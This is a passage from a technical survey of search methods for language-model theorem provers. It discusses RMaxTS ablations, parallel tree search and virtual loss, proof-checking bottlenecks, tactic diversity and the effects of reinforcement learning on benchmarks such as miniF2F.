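| After reinforcement learning | 4 × 6,400 | 23.7% | 25.3% |

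At 3,200 samples the tree was slightly ahead with one model and slightly behind with the other. At 4 × 6,400 samples it was ahead by four problems with one model and by three with the other, in one run each. Across all 371 ProofNet problems, the gap for the final model is larger, at 25.3% with the tree against 22.6% without it. But Xin and colleagues had used the validation problems in training, so the test set is the fairer measure.

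### Which parts of the search matter

Xin and colleagues removed one part of RMaxTS at a time and repeated the miniF2F test:

| Version | 4 × 6,400 samples, four runs | 16 × 6,400 samples, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 58.4% ± 0.5 | 60.2% |
| RMaxTS without the novelty reward | 58.2% ± 0.3 | 61.1% |
| RMaxTS with UCB1 instead of discounting | 58.6% ± 0.3 | 60.7% |
| RMaxTS without state comments | 58.4% ± 0.3 | 61.1% |
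| Full RMaxTS | 59.6% ± 0.6 | 62.7% |

Without the novelty reward, the search spreads its visits evenly. The program still cuts proofs at the first error, resumes from the valid part, and gives the model the true proof state, but this did not beat independent sampling at the smaller budget. Keeping valid beginnings seems to help only if the search also has a good way to choose which ones to continue.

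With UCB1 the reward is still there, but its influence fades too slowly. Xin and colleagues explain that UCB1 is designed for very long runs, in which there is time to explore every branch thoroughly. Discounting passes on the news that a branch has dried up much sooner. (Another table in the same paper gives 61.1% instead of 60.7% for this version at the larger budget, a difference of one problem.)

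The state comments show the model the actual goal. Without them, a model that had misjudged the proof state would resume from the same code and probably misjudge it again. In another published example, the model has to prove an inequality involving sin x. After reading the goal in the comment, it rearranges the inequality into the square of 3x sin x − 2, which can't be negative, and finishes in one tactic.

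At the larger budget, full RMaxTS proved six more problems than independent sampling, and removing any one of its three parts reduced that gain by four or five. The three losses add up to more than the whole gain. The parts may depend on one another, since a reward signal is of little use once it goes stale, and choosing a good node helps little if the model misreads the node's state. The single run of full RMaxTS could also have been lucky, which would make every part look important.

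Xin and colleagues also tried a sliding window, a variant introduced by Garivier and Moulines that averages only the last w rewards. At 4 × 6,400 samples, it scored 58.2% with w = 32, 59.1% with w = 64 and 58.4% with w = 128. They suggest that discounting works better because most nodes never get enough visits for the window to drop any rewards.

### How much a gap of six problems can show

Some of the 2.5-point gap could be luck, since a model that samples at random solves slightly different problems in each run. At the smaller budgets, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 0.7 points. If it is about 0.6 points at 16 × 6,400, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85. The observed gap is about three times that, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain all of it, though the true gap could easily be one point or four.

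The comparison at 4 × 6,400 is smaller but uses four runs per method. The gap is 1.2 points with a standard error of about 0.45, which is reasonable evidence that RMaxTS does better on these 244 problems. The ablations are less clear. Two of the reduced versions differ by only one problem, which is too little to be meaningful, but all three scored at least one point below RMaxTS over four runs.

The result for 16 × 6,400 samples may not be separate evidence, because it may pool four runs of 4 × 6,400 samples, which add up to the same total.

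The strength of the evidence that the gap would hold on other problems depends on how much the two sets of solved problems overlap, which Xin and colleagues do not report. If RMaxTS solved every problem that independent sampling did and six more, the evidence would be fairly strong, because two equally good methods would split six to nothing, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. If RMaxTS gained ten problems and lost four, the evidence would be weaker, because two equally good methods would produce an imbalance at least that large about 18% of the time.

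The choice of settings adds some doubt about the advantage of RMaxTS. Scores for the three window sizes differ by up to 0.9 points with no clear pattern, nearly as much as the gap between RMaxTS and independent sampling at the same budget. Xin and colleagues ran these tests on the miniF2F test set itself and report only one discount factor. If they also chose γ = 0.99 for its score there, the comparison is slightly biased towards RMaxTS. The ProofNet results, where this is less likely, also favour RMaxTS, but the advantage is based on only three or four problems.

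RMaxTS's lead was consistent, which suggests a real effect. Xin and colleagues ran the miniF2F comparison with the model before and after reinforcement learning, and with and without explanatory comments. RMaxTS was ahead in all four combinations, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points at 4 × 6,400 samples and by four to six problems at 16 × 6,400. These comparisons are not independent, because they share the same problems and use closely related models, but a lead due to chance alone would probably have reversed in at least one of them.

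The experiments measure how much the tree adds when the finished model is tested, but not how much it helped through the training data. That data included proofs that earlier versions of the model found by tree search, so the model that produced the independent samples had already benefited from the tree.

### The missing critic

In their 2024 preprint, Xin and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it focused on exploration and largely left out exploitation, the use of what the search has already learned. They propose training a critic to assess incomplete proofs so that the search can drop hopeless branches, and call this a difficult problem.

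The novelty reward can't replace a critic, because a new state is not necessarily closer to a proof. Each new state below a false goal, such as 2 + x = 5 for arbitrary x, still earns a reward, so RMaxTS would keep favoring the branch until the model stopped producing new states.

Two other provers, InternLM2.5-StepProver and HunyuanProver, used critics in their tree searches soon afterwards. *Prover Agent* (2025) groups them with V1.5 as tree-search provers, but both are step-level provers, so their gains don't show what a critic would add to truncate-and-resume. DeepSeek's next prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, doesn't use tree search.

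*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) combines a critic with whole proofs in a different kind of tree, whose nodes are steps of a plan in ordinary language. One model proposes four possible next steps, a second model, the critic, scores each step between 0 and 1, and a prover writes several complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far. A node's reward is the critic's score plus the share of those proofs that Lean accepts. Since an accepted proof already solves the theorem, that share is zero until the search succeeds, and only the critic's score guides the search.

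With the same prover and 32 proofs per problem, the search reached 84.2% on the miniF2F test set, averaged over five runs, compared with 82.4% for independent sampling. On 659 problems from the Putnam contest, it solved 26, compared with 18 for independent sampling. The prover never receives Lean's proof states or error messages, although removing the state comments from V1.5 eliminated most of its gain. The plan gives the prover new information for each attempt, which may be why the search works without Lean's feedback. The advantage over independent sampling combines the effects of the plans and the critic, so it is only indirect evidence for the critic that Xin and colleagues proposed.

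## How many model queries are run at the same time?

The number ranges from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on what one counts. GPT-f samples 32 steps for one goal in a single batch. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 runs 256 searches on each machine with 32 workers per search, so up to 8,192 expansions can be under way there at once. (A worker is a thread that repeats the search loop: it selects a state, queries the model, has the result checked and updates the tree.)

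Provers run work in parallel at four levels:

| Level | What gets faster | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Several samples from one prompt | Each expansion | Reach deeper states sooner |
| Several workers on one tree | The search for one hard theorem | Use results that have not come back yet |
| Many separate trees | A whole benchmark or training run, or repeated attempts at one theorem | Pass findings from one tree to another |
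| Proof checking on separate processors | Everything that waits for the proof assistant | Shorten a single slow check, or help if the model is the slower part |

None of these levels removes the need to wait for one step before asking for the next. A step-level prover can't query the model about the second state of a proof until the proof assistant has returned that state. A ten-step proof therefore takes at least ten rounds of querying and checking, however much hardware is available. Truncate-and-resume can take fewer rounds because one completion can add several valid steps.

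### Three ways to share the work

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer Go. In 2008, Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik, in *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compared three ways of using a 16-core machine in their Go program, Mango:

- **Leaf parallelization:** one thread selects a position at the edge of the tree, and every thread plays a simulated game from there.
- **Root parallelization:** each thread builds its own tree for the same starting position. When time runs out, the program adds up the results for each possible move and plays the best one.
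- **Tree parallelization:** all threads work on one shared tree.

The speed-up from using several threads was measured by how many more games per second the program played and by how much stronger it became. A strength speed-up of 8.5 means that a single thread would need 8.5 times as long to play equally well.

| Method, 16 threads | Speed-up in games per second | Strength speed-up |
|---|---|---|
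| Leaf | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Root | 16 | 14.9 |
| Tree, without virtual loss | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Tree, with virtual loss | 9.1 | 8.5 |

Leaf parallelization did badly because the program had to wait for the longest of the 16 games, and because further games from one position add little once the first eight have all been losses. Sampling 32 tactics from one prompt resembles leaf parallelization, but extra samples are more useful than extra games because they can be different tactics, each giving another chance to find the right one.

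In one test, root parallelization with four threads gave a strength speed-up of 6.5, more than the number of threads. Chaslot and colleagues suggest that a single search spent too long on one promising-looking line, while separate trees got stuck in different places. On a smaller board, also with four threads, root and tree parallelization were about equally strong.

Threads that share a tree also have to wait while others read or update the same part of it. These waits mattered in Go, where one thread played 3,400 games per second. They should matter much less in a prover, where workers spend most of their time waiting for the model or the proof assistant. A prover's workers still choose what to try next before earlier results are back, which is the other problem with sharing a tree.

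### Virtual loss

Suppose a node has two branches, A with 8 rewards in 10 visits and B with 6 in 10. UCB1 gives A a score of 1.574 and B a score of 1.374, so the first worker goes to A. The records don't change until that worker finishes, so if all 32 workers arrive before then, they all go to A.

Virtual loss prevents this by counting each unfinished visit as a visit with zero reward. If t workers are currently in a branch and T workers are in all the branches of the node, the score becomes

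$$\frac{W}{N+t} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{total}}+T)}{N+t}}$$

The first worker lowers A's average from 8/10 to 8/11, and the second lowers it to 8/12:

| Worker | Score of A | Score of B | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.574 | 1.374 | A |
| Second | 1.471 | 1.380 | A |
| Third | 1.384 | 1.386 | B |

If none of the first eight workers finishes before all eight are assigned, five go to A and three to B. When a worker finishes, the program replaces its temporary zero with the true reward. V1.5 handles virtual loss this way, but scores branches with discounted UCB instead of UCB1.

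The temporary zeros can badly distort the average reward of a branch with few visits. If a branch has had two visits and both earned a reward of 1, its average is 1. Six workers exploring it at the same time add six zeros, which lower the average to 2/8, and the search may then send later workers to branches that are clearly worse.

*Watch the Unobserved* makes a milder correction by adding unfinished visits to the visit counts and leaving the average reward alone. In the example above, A's average would stay at 0.8 and only its exploration bonus would shrink. The first eight workers would go to A and the ninth to B. This works well when one branch really is better, but it spreads the workers less. *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) treats the two methods as alternative ways of adjusting a node's record before the results arrive.

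A program with only one worker can have the same problem. Many game programs collect several states from the tree and run the neural network on them as one batch, as *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes. The program must choose the later states before the network has evaluated the earlier ones. HTPS uses virtual loss for this reason.

### What stale results cost

Virtual loss spreads the workers across the search tree, but they still select nodes before all earlier results have come back. *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) calls tree search intrinsically sequential because each selection is supposed to use the outcome of every earlier one. With 32 workers, a selection can lack up to 31 of those outcomes.

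The effect is greatest when the tree is small. V1.5's tree starts with only the root, so all 32 workers must expand it, and their first completions amount to independent whole proofs. Those completions are a tiny part of the 6,400-sample budget, but something similar happens whenever the search finds a good new branch and several workers enter it at once. Xin and colleagues report no run with fewer workers per tree, so the size of any loss to RMaxTS is unknown. Their published scores already include any such loss.

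In best-first search, each parallel worker takes a different state out of the queue, but some of these are states that a single worker would have left for later. Suppose the queue contains A with a score of −0.51 and B with a score of −1.39, and the best continuation of A has a probability of 0.9. A single worker would expand A, find a state with a score of −0.51 + ln 0.9 ≈ −0.62, and expand that next. Two workers would expand A and B at the same time. If the budget is a fixed number of expansions, the expansion of B may be wasted.

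Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues (2026), in *TREETHINK*, measured the trade-off. TreeThink is an open library that runs tree searches for Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq). They took 32 miniF2F problems in Isabelle, kept the model and the search budget fixed, and varied the number of expansions that could run at once. Each row is an average of four runs:

| Concurrency | Problems solved, of 32 | Time per problem | Speed-up |
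|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.50 | 3.72 min | 1.00 |
| 2 | 17.75 | 2.42 min | 1.53 |
| 4 | 17.00 | 1.05 min | 3.54 |
| 8 | 17.75 | 0.74 min | 5.02 |
| 16 | 16.25 | 0.46 min | 8.08 |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy from parallel queries as small in one place and as zero in another. The table supports the first description. Every parallel setting solved fewer problems than the sequential one, and the largest drop was 2.25 problems, or 7 percentage points. The decline isn't steady, though, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so differences of about one problem could be noise. A user who cares about the number of theorems proved could use some of the saved time to run a second search on the unsolved problems.

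### The set-up of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

Xin and colleagues combine all the levels except the batch of samples from one prompt. Each of the 256 runners on a machine conducts a tree search, and 32 workers share each tree. Each graphics processor (GPU) has its own copy of the language model and generates proofs in batches of 512. Lean runs on a separate cluster with thousands of processor cores.

A tree can supply at most 32 requests at a time, so filling one batch of 512 takes 16 trees, or more if some of their workers are waiting for Lean. The 8,192 workers on a machine could fill 16 batches. Generation and checking are asynchronous, so the GPUs can work on requests from other trees while Lean checks the previous completions.

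Xin and colleagues call the 256 runners "root parallelization", citing a 2008 paper by Chaslot and colleagues. In that paper, the term means searching several trees for one position and merging their results at the end. V1.5 does run several trees per theorem, 16 of them with a budget of 16 × 6,400 samples. At that budget, at most 16 of the 256 runners can work on the same theorem, and the others must be working on different ones. Running different theorems at the same time makes a benchmark finish sooner but does not add to the search for any one proof.

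Xin and colleagues also don't describe merging the trees. A Go program merges its trees because it has to choose one move from all the evidence, whereas a prover can stop as soon as any tree contains a proof. So V1.5 can run 16 × 32 = 512 queries at a time on one theorem if all its trees run together, and 32 if they run one after another.

### Running the proof assistant in parallel

When a search jumps to another branch, the proof assistant has to be in that branch's proof state. The simplest way to get there is to start a new process and rerun the proof from the beginning. V1.5 does this, running every check in a separate sandboxed process.

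Much of the work in a fresh process is loading Mathlib. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a prover that built on V1.5's scheduler but kept Mathlib loaded between checks, which saved about 10 seconds per check on average. In a test of 5,000 proofs for *AXLE* (2026), a cloud service for Lean, starting a fresh process for each proof was only about twice as slow as two better-organised services. The median proof in that test needed less than a second of checking. When a process is reused, one request can affect the next, so AXLE isolates every request. This makes it slower than the long-running pool of Lean processes it was tested against.

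Step-level provers can also save the proof state itself. In REAP, which runs its search inside Lean, each node stores a snapshot in Lean's own format. To expand a node, the program restores the snapshot, runs a tactic and saves the result, without repeating the earlier proof steps. LeanTree, by Kripner and colleagues, can likewise start from any intermediate state, and it keeps a pool of Lean processes that grows or shrinks with demand.

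*Aristotle* makes its Lean processes stateless. Each request contains everything needed to rebuild the proof state, so any process on any machine can answer it, and the team can add or remove machines during a run.

Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *ProofWala*, built a pool of copied environments for Lean and Rocq. Their search keeps a fixed number of the best states at each depth and drops the rest. For each state it does the following:

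1. The model proposes several tactics.
2. The program looks in the pool for proof-assistant processes that are already in this state. If there are none, it starts new ones.
3. The copies run the tactics in parallel, and the program records which state each copy is now in.
4. When it has done this for every state at the current depth, it keeps the best new states and moves on.

In the published pseudocode, the program goes through the states one at a time, so it works in parallel only when checking a single state's tactics.

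Thakur and colleagues also connected ProofWala to Isabelle through PISA but found it impractical to run many copies. Each copy needs a full Isabelle installation and a saved image of its libraries, which together take tens of gigabytes. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) suggests that this is now less of an obstacle. Its server ran 32 workers on a machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory. They checked 53 pieces of proof per second in total, or 15 if each theory (an Isabelle source file) got a new session. The test used scripted proofs and no model, so these rates are for the checker alone.

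Agents that revise proofs use similar tools. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes one that lets an agent run several tactics on one proof state at the same time, using a pool of Lean processes with Mathlib already loaded.

Parallel searches also need time limits, because a tactic that never finishes would occupy its worker indefinitely. REAP stops a tactic after 10 seconds, or earlier if it exceeds a limit on heartbeats, Lean's measure of computing work. V1.5 allows 300 seconds for a whole proof, and TreeThink allowed 120 seconds per check in its experiments. TreeThink also caches proofs it has already sent to the proof assistant, so it doesn't recheck an identical proof from another branch.

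Saved states make the final check more important. A REAP search may mark a theorem as solved although a tactic has postponed part of the proof. The program therefore returns to the original state, replays the chosen tactics in order and runs Lean's ordinary checks on the resulting proof. Aristotle writes the proof as a complete Lean file and runs it.

Checking proofs during the search is harder if the branches are separate. A later version of the standard interface to Lean rechecks the entire proof after every tactic. If a tactic such as `have` leaves two goals and the prover works on them in separate branches, neither branch contains the other's solution, so the proof looks incomplete in both and the check rejects correct work. LeanTree avoids this by checking only the part of the proof that each tactic adds.

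### Is the model or the checker the bottleneck?

The answer depends on the prover, and few papers measure it directly.

Increasing the number of processors used for checking from 8 to 20 raised ProofWala's miniF2F score in five attempts from 22.54% to 26.23%, or nine more problems, and reduced the average time from 83.3 to 74.6 seconds. That is only about 10% less time, so checking was probably not the main delay. The average may understate the speedup, though, if it includes the extra problems, which were presumably harder.

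The model was probably the bottleneck in TreeThink's Isabelle test. The default scoring rule uses log-probabilities and doesn't call the proof assistant, so Isabelle mainly had to check finished candidates. All the runs used a single GPU, so the eightfold speed-up means that the sequential search had left most of the GPU's capacity unused.

LeanTree's experiments used 59 GPU-hours and 450 CPU-hours on a machine with 8 GPUs and 192 CPUs. If the GPUs were busy throughout, the run took about 7.4 hours, and the CPUs could have supplied about 1,400 CPU-hours in that time. The experiments used about a third of that, which suggests that the model was the bottleneck.

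Wang and colleagues don't name a bottleneck for REAP, but their figures allow an estimate. A full miniF2F run took about 3 hours on 800 processor cores, or 2,400 core-hours, and the tactic checks took 805 hours in total. If each check used one core, the cores spent about a third of their time on checks, so Lean was probably not the bottleneck overall.

Individual searches may still have waited for Lean. The median check took 43 milliseconds, but the average was about half a second because a few slow tactics account for most of the time. Almost 10% of checks took more than a second, and if these are spread at random, nearly half of REAP's batches of six contain at least one. Further training made checks slower. The median was only 12 milliseconds in the version trained on existing proofs, which wrote simpler tactics.

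Xin and colleagues report no timings for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, but they assigned thousands of cores to Lean, which suggests that checking whole proofs would otherwise have held up the GPUs.

Adding processors eventually stops helping. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports a training run that checks whole proofs in batches of 256. Doubling the number of Lean workers from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15%, but increasing it to 96 added less than 1%. The paper attributes this to the slowest checks, which determine when a batch finishes, as the longest game did in Go. The machine may also have run out of cores, since a related test in the paper used one with 72. An asynchronous search avoids most of the delay from slow checks, because each one holds up only the worker waiting for it.

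## How different are the proofs that the branches try?

Parallel queries with the same prompt often return much the same answer because they draw from the same probabilities. Suppose a policy gives five tactics the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Eight independent samples then contain about 3.1 different tactics on average, and 32 samples contain about 4.6. Virtual loss sends workers to different states but doesn't change what the policy proposes at each one, so it doesn't reduce this repetition.

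### Kinds of overlap

Samples can overlap even when their text differs. *CARTS* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search method for Lean, gives the example of `intro h` and `intro H`. Both tactics move an assumption into the list of available facts and differ only in the name they give it. Samples can also reach different states while following the same plan. At some states, most of a policy's tactics may begin a proof by contradiction and hardly any try induction.

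| What the samples share | Possible measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Share of distinct tactics | Different tactics with the same effect |
| Resulting state | Share of tactics that lead to a new state | Different states on the way to the same proof |
| Plan | Number of different opening tactics, or similarity between the resulting states | Proofs that open alike and then diverge |
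| Theorems proved | Overlap between the sets of solved problems | Different proofs of the same theorem |

Branches overlap more when the search tries more tactics at each state. *3D-Prover* (Lamont et al., 2024) measured this for ReProver, a small step-level prover for Lean, by calculating the share of tactics at a state that produced a goal or error message no other tactic there had produced. The share was 83.9% for the eight most probable tactics and 71.1% for the 32 most probable. Because the search cannot expand an error message, the paper also reported results for only the tactics that Lean accepted. Of these, 85.3% led to a new goal with eight tactics per state and 72.3% with 32.

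Plans are harder to count, because a program can't easily tell whether two unfinished proofs use the same idea. The opening tactic is a rough guide, since two proofs that both start with `have` may state quite different intermediate claims.

### Temperature and mixed prompts

The simplest way to get more varied samples is to raise the sampling temperature. At temperature T, the program raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a temperature of 1.2 changes these to 0.86 and 0.14, while a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 0.975 and 0.025.

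Jiang and colleagues tested Thor at two temperatures. It proved 57.0% of the PISA test theorems at 1.2 and 55.7% at 1.0, a difference of about 39 theorems out of 3,000. They report one score for each setting, so some of the gap may be luck, and two settings are too few to find the best temperature.

Another approach is to vary the prompt. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 can write explanatory comments before its tactics, or only the tactics. Its developers tried each mode alone and then gave half of the samples to each:

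| Mode | Samples per theorem | Independent sampling | RMaxTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics only | 16 × 6,400 | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| With comments | 16 × 6,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| Half of each | 16 × 6,400 | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Half of each | 32 × 6,400 | 61.1% | 63.5% |

At equal budgets, mixing the modes raised the RMaxTS score by 0.4 points, or one miniF2F problem. Doubling the budget added another 0.4 points, giving the headline 63.5%. The model from before reinforcement learning gained nothing from mixing at this budget with RMaxTS.

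The mixture gained only one problem, but it did so while giving half its samples to a mode that solved eight fewer by itself. This suggests that the two modes solve partly different problems. The developers found that the model plans more systematically when it writes comments, and makes better use of Lean's automatic tactics for calculations when it doesn't.

### MPS-Prover: several rules for choosing states

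A best-first search with one critic repeats that critic's mistakes in every branch. If the critic overrates the states that a simplifying tactic leaves, the search keeps expanding such states. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MPS-Prover*, present a step-level prover for Lean that uses four rules instead of one. In each round, it does the following:

1. The policy samples eight tactics for each of the current states. There are at most four of these, so the round produces up to 32 candidates.
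2. The critic picks the candidate that it estimates to be closest to a finished proof.
3. A second rule picks by tactic, using scores that the researchers assigned by hand. Tactics that restructure a proof, such as `induction`, score high, and simplifying tactics such as `norm_num` score low.
4. A third rule picks the state with the fewest separate cases.
5. A fourth rule picks the state with the shortest text.
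6. The picks become the current states for the next round. If several rules choose the same state, the search keeps it once.

Every rule misjudges some states. The shortest state, for example, may be impossible to prove. Lean's tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with `False`, which is about as short as a goal can be but has a proof only if the assumptions contradict one another. Another rule can choose that state even if the critic rates it poorly, but it can also keep a good state that the critic underrates.

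Liang and colleagues compared MPS-Prover's search with best-first search using the same policy and critic. Because MPS-Prover expands up to four states per round, they gave best-first search four times as many passes. At the smallest budget, MPS-Prover proved 165 problems in the miniF2F test set (67.62%) and best-first search proved 162 (66.39%). They report that the gap widened at larger budgets. MPS-Prover reached 72.54% with 64 passes and 75.82% with repeated searches on the remaining problems.

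They also replaced one rule at a time with a random choice, at the 64-pass budget:

| Rule replaced by a random choice | Problems proved, of 244 |
|---|---|
| None | 177 |
| Tactic scores | 174 |
| Fewest cases | 173 |
| Shortest state | 172 |
| Critic | 164 |

The critic matters most. Each hand-written rule solved only three to five more problems than random choice, a difference close to what luck could produce. Random choice also adds variety, so this test measures how good the rules are rather than how much it helps to keep four different states. Only the comparison with best-first search gives evidence about that.

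On problems that both methods solved, MPS-Prover's proofs were shorter and used a wider range of tactics for their length. Liang and colleagues measure this range by dividing the number of different tactics in a proof by its number of steps. The measure favours short proofs, since a one-step proof always scores 1. It also measures variety only within a finished proof, so two branches that try the same proof could both score highly.

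### Choosing tactics that do different things

3D-Prover filters tactics before Lean runs them. ReProver proposes 64 tactics for a state, and the filter keeps 8, 16 or 32 of them. To judge which tactics would have the same effect, Lamont and colleagues trained a second model on about half a million recorded tactic attempts. Given a goal and a tactic, this model predicts whether Lean will accept the tactic, how long the check will take and what the response will be. Internally, it represents the tactic as a vector that reflects the predicted effect.

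The filter then uses a determinantal point process, a method of random selection that favours sets whose members are both good and unlike one another. Each tactic is an arrow. The direction stands for its predicted effect, and the length stands for its quality, which can be the policy's probability alone or can include the other predictions. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the square of the volume that its arrows span. For a set of two tactics, this gives

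$$P(i,j) \propto q_i^2\,q_j^2\,(1-c_{ij}^2)$$

where q is a tactic's quality and c is the similarity between the two directions. If both arrows point the same way, c = 1 and the probability is zero.

Suppose tactics A and B have qualities of 1.0 and 0.9 and nearly the same effect (c = 0.95), while C has a quality of 0.5 but a different effect (c = 0.2 with either). Ranking by quality would always choose A and B. The filter chooses A and B 15% of the time, A and C 47%, and B and C 38%.

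Lamont and colleagues compared the filter with taking the most probable tactics and with taking random ones from the same 64. The scores are for one best-first search per problem on the miniF2F test set, and the figures for random choice and 3D-Prover are averages over four runs:

| Tactics kept per state | Most probable | Random | 3D-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.4% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 26.5% | 25.4% | 27.3% |
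| 32 | 27.8% | 27.4% | 28.2% |

With 3D-Prover's filter, the search proves about five more problems when it keeps eight tactics and one more when it keeps 32. Keeping the 16 most probable tactics beat 3D-Prover with eight, so when there is time to check more tactics, doing so helps more than the filter. The filter is more useful when checks are slow or the search is meant to be narrow and deep.

The filter seems to help more when it chooses tactics with different predicted effects than when it chooses tactics with different wording. On the validation set, with eight tactics per state, the score fell from 25.0% to 23.0% when the researchers replaced the second model with one that represents only a tactic's wording.

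CARTS makes its selection after Lean has checked the tactics, so it can compare the actual states. It builds up a set of at most eight tactics, each time adding the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,v-(1-\lambda)\,\max_{s'}\,\mathrm{sim}(s,s')$$

Here v is the policy's confidence in the tactic, adjusted for length, and s is the state that the tactic produces. The second term is the similarity between s and the closest state s′ already in the set. The set starts with the current state, so the method also penalises tactics that change almost nothing.

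With λ = 0.8, a tactic with a confidence of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.49, while one with a confidence of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.50 and is tried first. With λ = 0.9, which Yang and colleagues used for their two larger models, the first tactic would score higher, at 0.67 against 0.63. The method therefore changes the policy's ranking of two tactics only when their confidences are close.

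They tested one search per problem on the miniF2F test set. The last column adds only the diverse selection to Monte Carlo tree search:

| Policy | Best-first search | MCTS | MCTS with diverse selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver, 229 million parameters | 35.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus, 1.8 billion | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| StepProver, 7 billion | 48.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

Compared with ordinary MCTS, diverse selection solved one fewer problem with the smallest model, and four and six more with the other two. With StepProver, it solved only one more problem than best-first search. The full method, which adds a new critic, scored 37.7%, 41.0% and 49.6%.

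One of its proofs shows how small the effect on a single choice can be. For the theorem that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20, diverse selection moved the right first tactic from eighth in ReProver's list to sixth. Yang and colleagues argue that such a small change matters because the search would otherwise spend many expansions in the branches under higher-ranked tactics.

### What variety costs

Less probable tactics are more varied, but Lean rejects more of them. In Lamont and colleagues' tests with eight tactics per state, Lean accepted 33.4% of randomly chosen tactics and 39.0% of the most probable ones. Among accepted tactics, 89.9% of the random ones led to a new goal, compared with 85.3% of the most probable. Random choice therefore gave roughly 2.4 new states per expansion, compared with 2.7 for the most probable tactics, and it also proved fewer theorems.

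3D-Prover can avoid some of this loss because its quality score can include the predicted chance that Lean accepts a tactic. With a high weight on that prediction, the acceptance rate rose to 56.5%. But an accepted tactic isn't necessarily useful, and the researchers don't report how many theorems the prover proved at that setting.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues noticed with DT-Solver that false proof paths tend to vary more than correct ones, so variety along a single branch may even be a warning sign. This is not a reason to avoid trying different tactics at one state, since each resulting branch can still follow a consistent line of argument.

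### Does training narrow what a prover tries?

When a prover learns from its own proofs, training makes the tactics in those proofs more probable, and later searches find more proofs like them. If this lowers the probability of an unusual opening from 0.05 to 0.01, the chance that 32 samples include it falls from 81% to 28%.

Training should narrow a prover's choice of tactics to some extent, so that it stops proposing bad ones. But learning from many easy proofs can also teach a model to rely on a few general-purpose tactics. Liang and colleagues therefore removed theorems with proofs of three steps or fewer, which made up about 40% of their training data. They also removed steps that left the state unchanged. The filtering saved training time, and MPS-Prover proved 177 problems with it and 176 without it.

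The most direct evidence of narrowing comes from *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026), which sampled whole proofs from the final DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 model, trained with reinforcement learning. The model solved 38 miniF2F test problems with 16 samples per problem, and 42 with either 32 or 64. For 49% of the theorems, all the samples Burton examined opened with the same kind of tactic. Across all theorems, `have`, `rw` and `norm_num` accounted for 65% of the openings.

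Burton then forced the model to vary how its proofs began. Most of the prompts ended with a first tactic, such as `intro` or `simp`, taken from a fixed list of 14, and the model had to continue from there. With 16 samples, this solved 55 problems instead of 38, including 35 of the original 38 and 20 new ones. Over three runs, the average gain was 12.3 problems.

Other changes to the prompt helped less or did harm:

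| Change to the prompt, 16 samples | Problems solved, of 244 |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Meaningless comments | 25 |
| Reworded instructions | 38 |
| Hints in ordinary language about which tactic to use | 48 |
| Fixed openings | 55 |

Varying the prompt helped only when it pointed the model to a different first step. Expanding several children of the root in a search tree has the same effect.

These results show that the model repeated itself, but they are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause. Burton sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which reduces variety in any model. Goedel-Prover, which learned only from existing proofs, also solved no more problems with 32 samples than with 16. It solved ten fewer problems on average with forced openings, but its baseline score was much higher, which Burton acknowledges could explain the difference.

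Burton blames reinforcement learning mainly because V1.5's base model, which had gone through neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, solved none of the problems. In DeepSeek's own tests, the same base model solved 29.7% of the problems with 128 samples, but its prompt included three worked examples, while Burton's prompts had none. The final model also scored far lower in Burton's tests than in DeepSeek's, at 17% against 50% with 32 samples, so the plateau may partly be due to Burton's set-up. Burton's limit of 1,024 tokens per proof was half of DeepSeek's, which may explain some of the gap.

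DeepSeek's results allow a better comparison, between the model just before reinforcement learning and the model just after it. If the training had removed useful variety, the earlier model should catch up as the number of samples grows. Burton cites work on ordinary mathematics and coding problems in which base models did overtake their trained versions in this way. V1.5 shows no sign of it:

| Independent samples per theorem | Before reinforcement learning | After | Lead |
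|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.2% | 50.0% | 1.8 points |
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 1.2 points |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 1.6 points |
| 16 × 6,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 2.8 points |

The trained model may still try fewer plans per theorem, but any loss of variety didn't cost it its lead, even with 102,400 samples.

REAP's training history suggests the same thing. Wang, Ren and colleagues put the prover through five stages of reinforcement learning, and late in the process they kept at most two of the shortest proofs of each theorem for training. The last version solved 79.9% of the miniF2F test set, and all the versions together solved 81.1%, so earlier versions solved only three problems that the last one didn't. Even those three may not be lost abilities, because the searches are random and the last version might have solved some of them on another try. However, these figures count theorems solved,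 so they wouldn't show whether a model had gone from five ways of proving a theorem to one.

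## What does the search cost, and what does more search buy?

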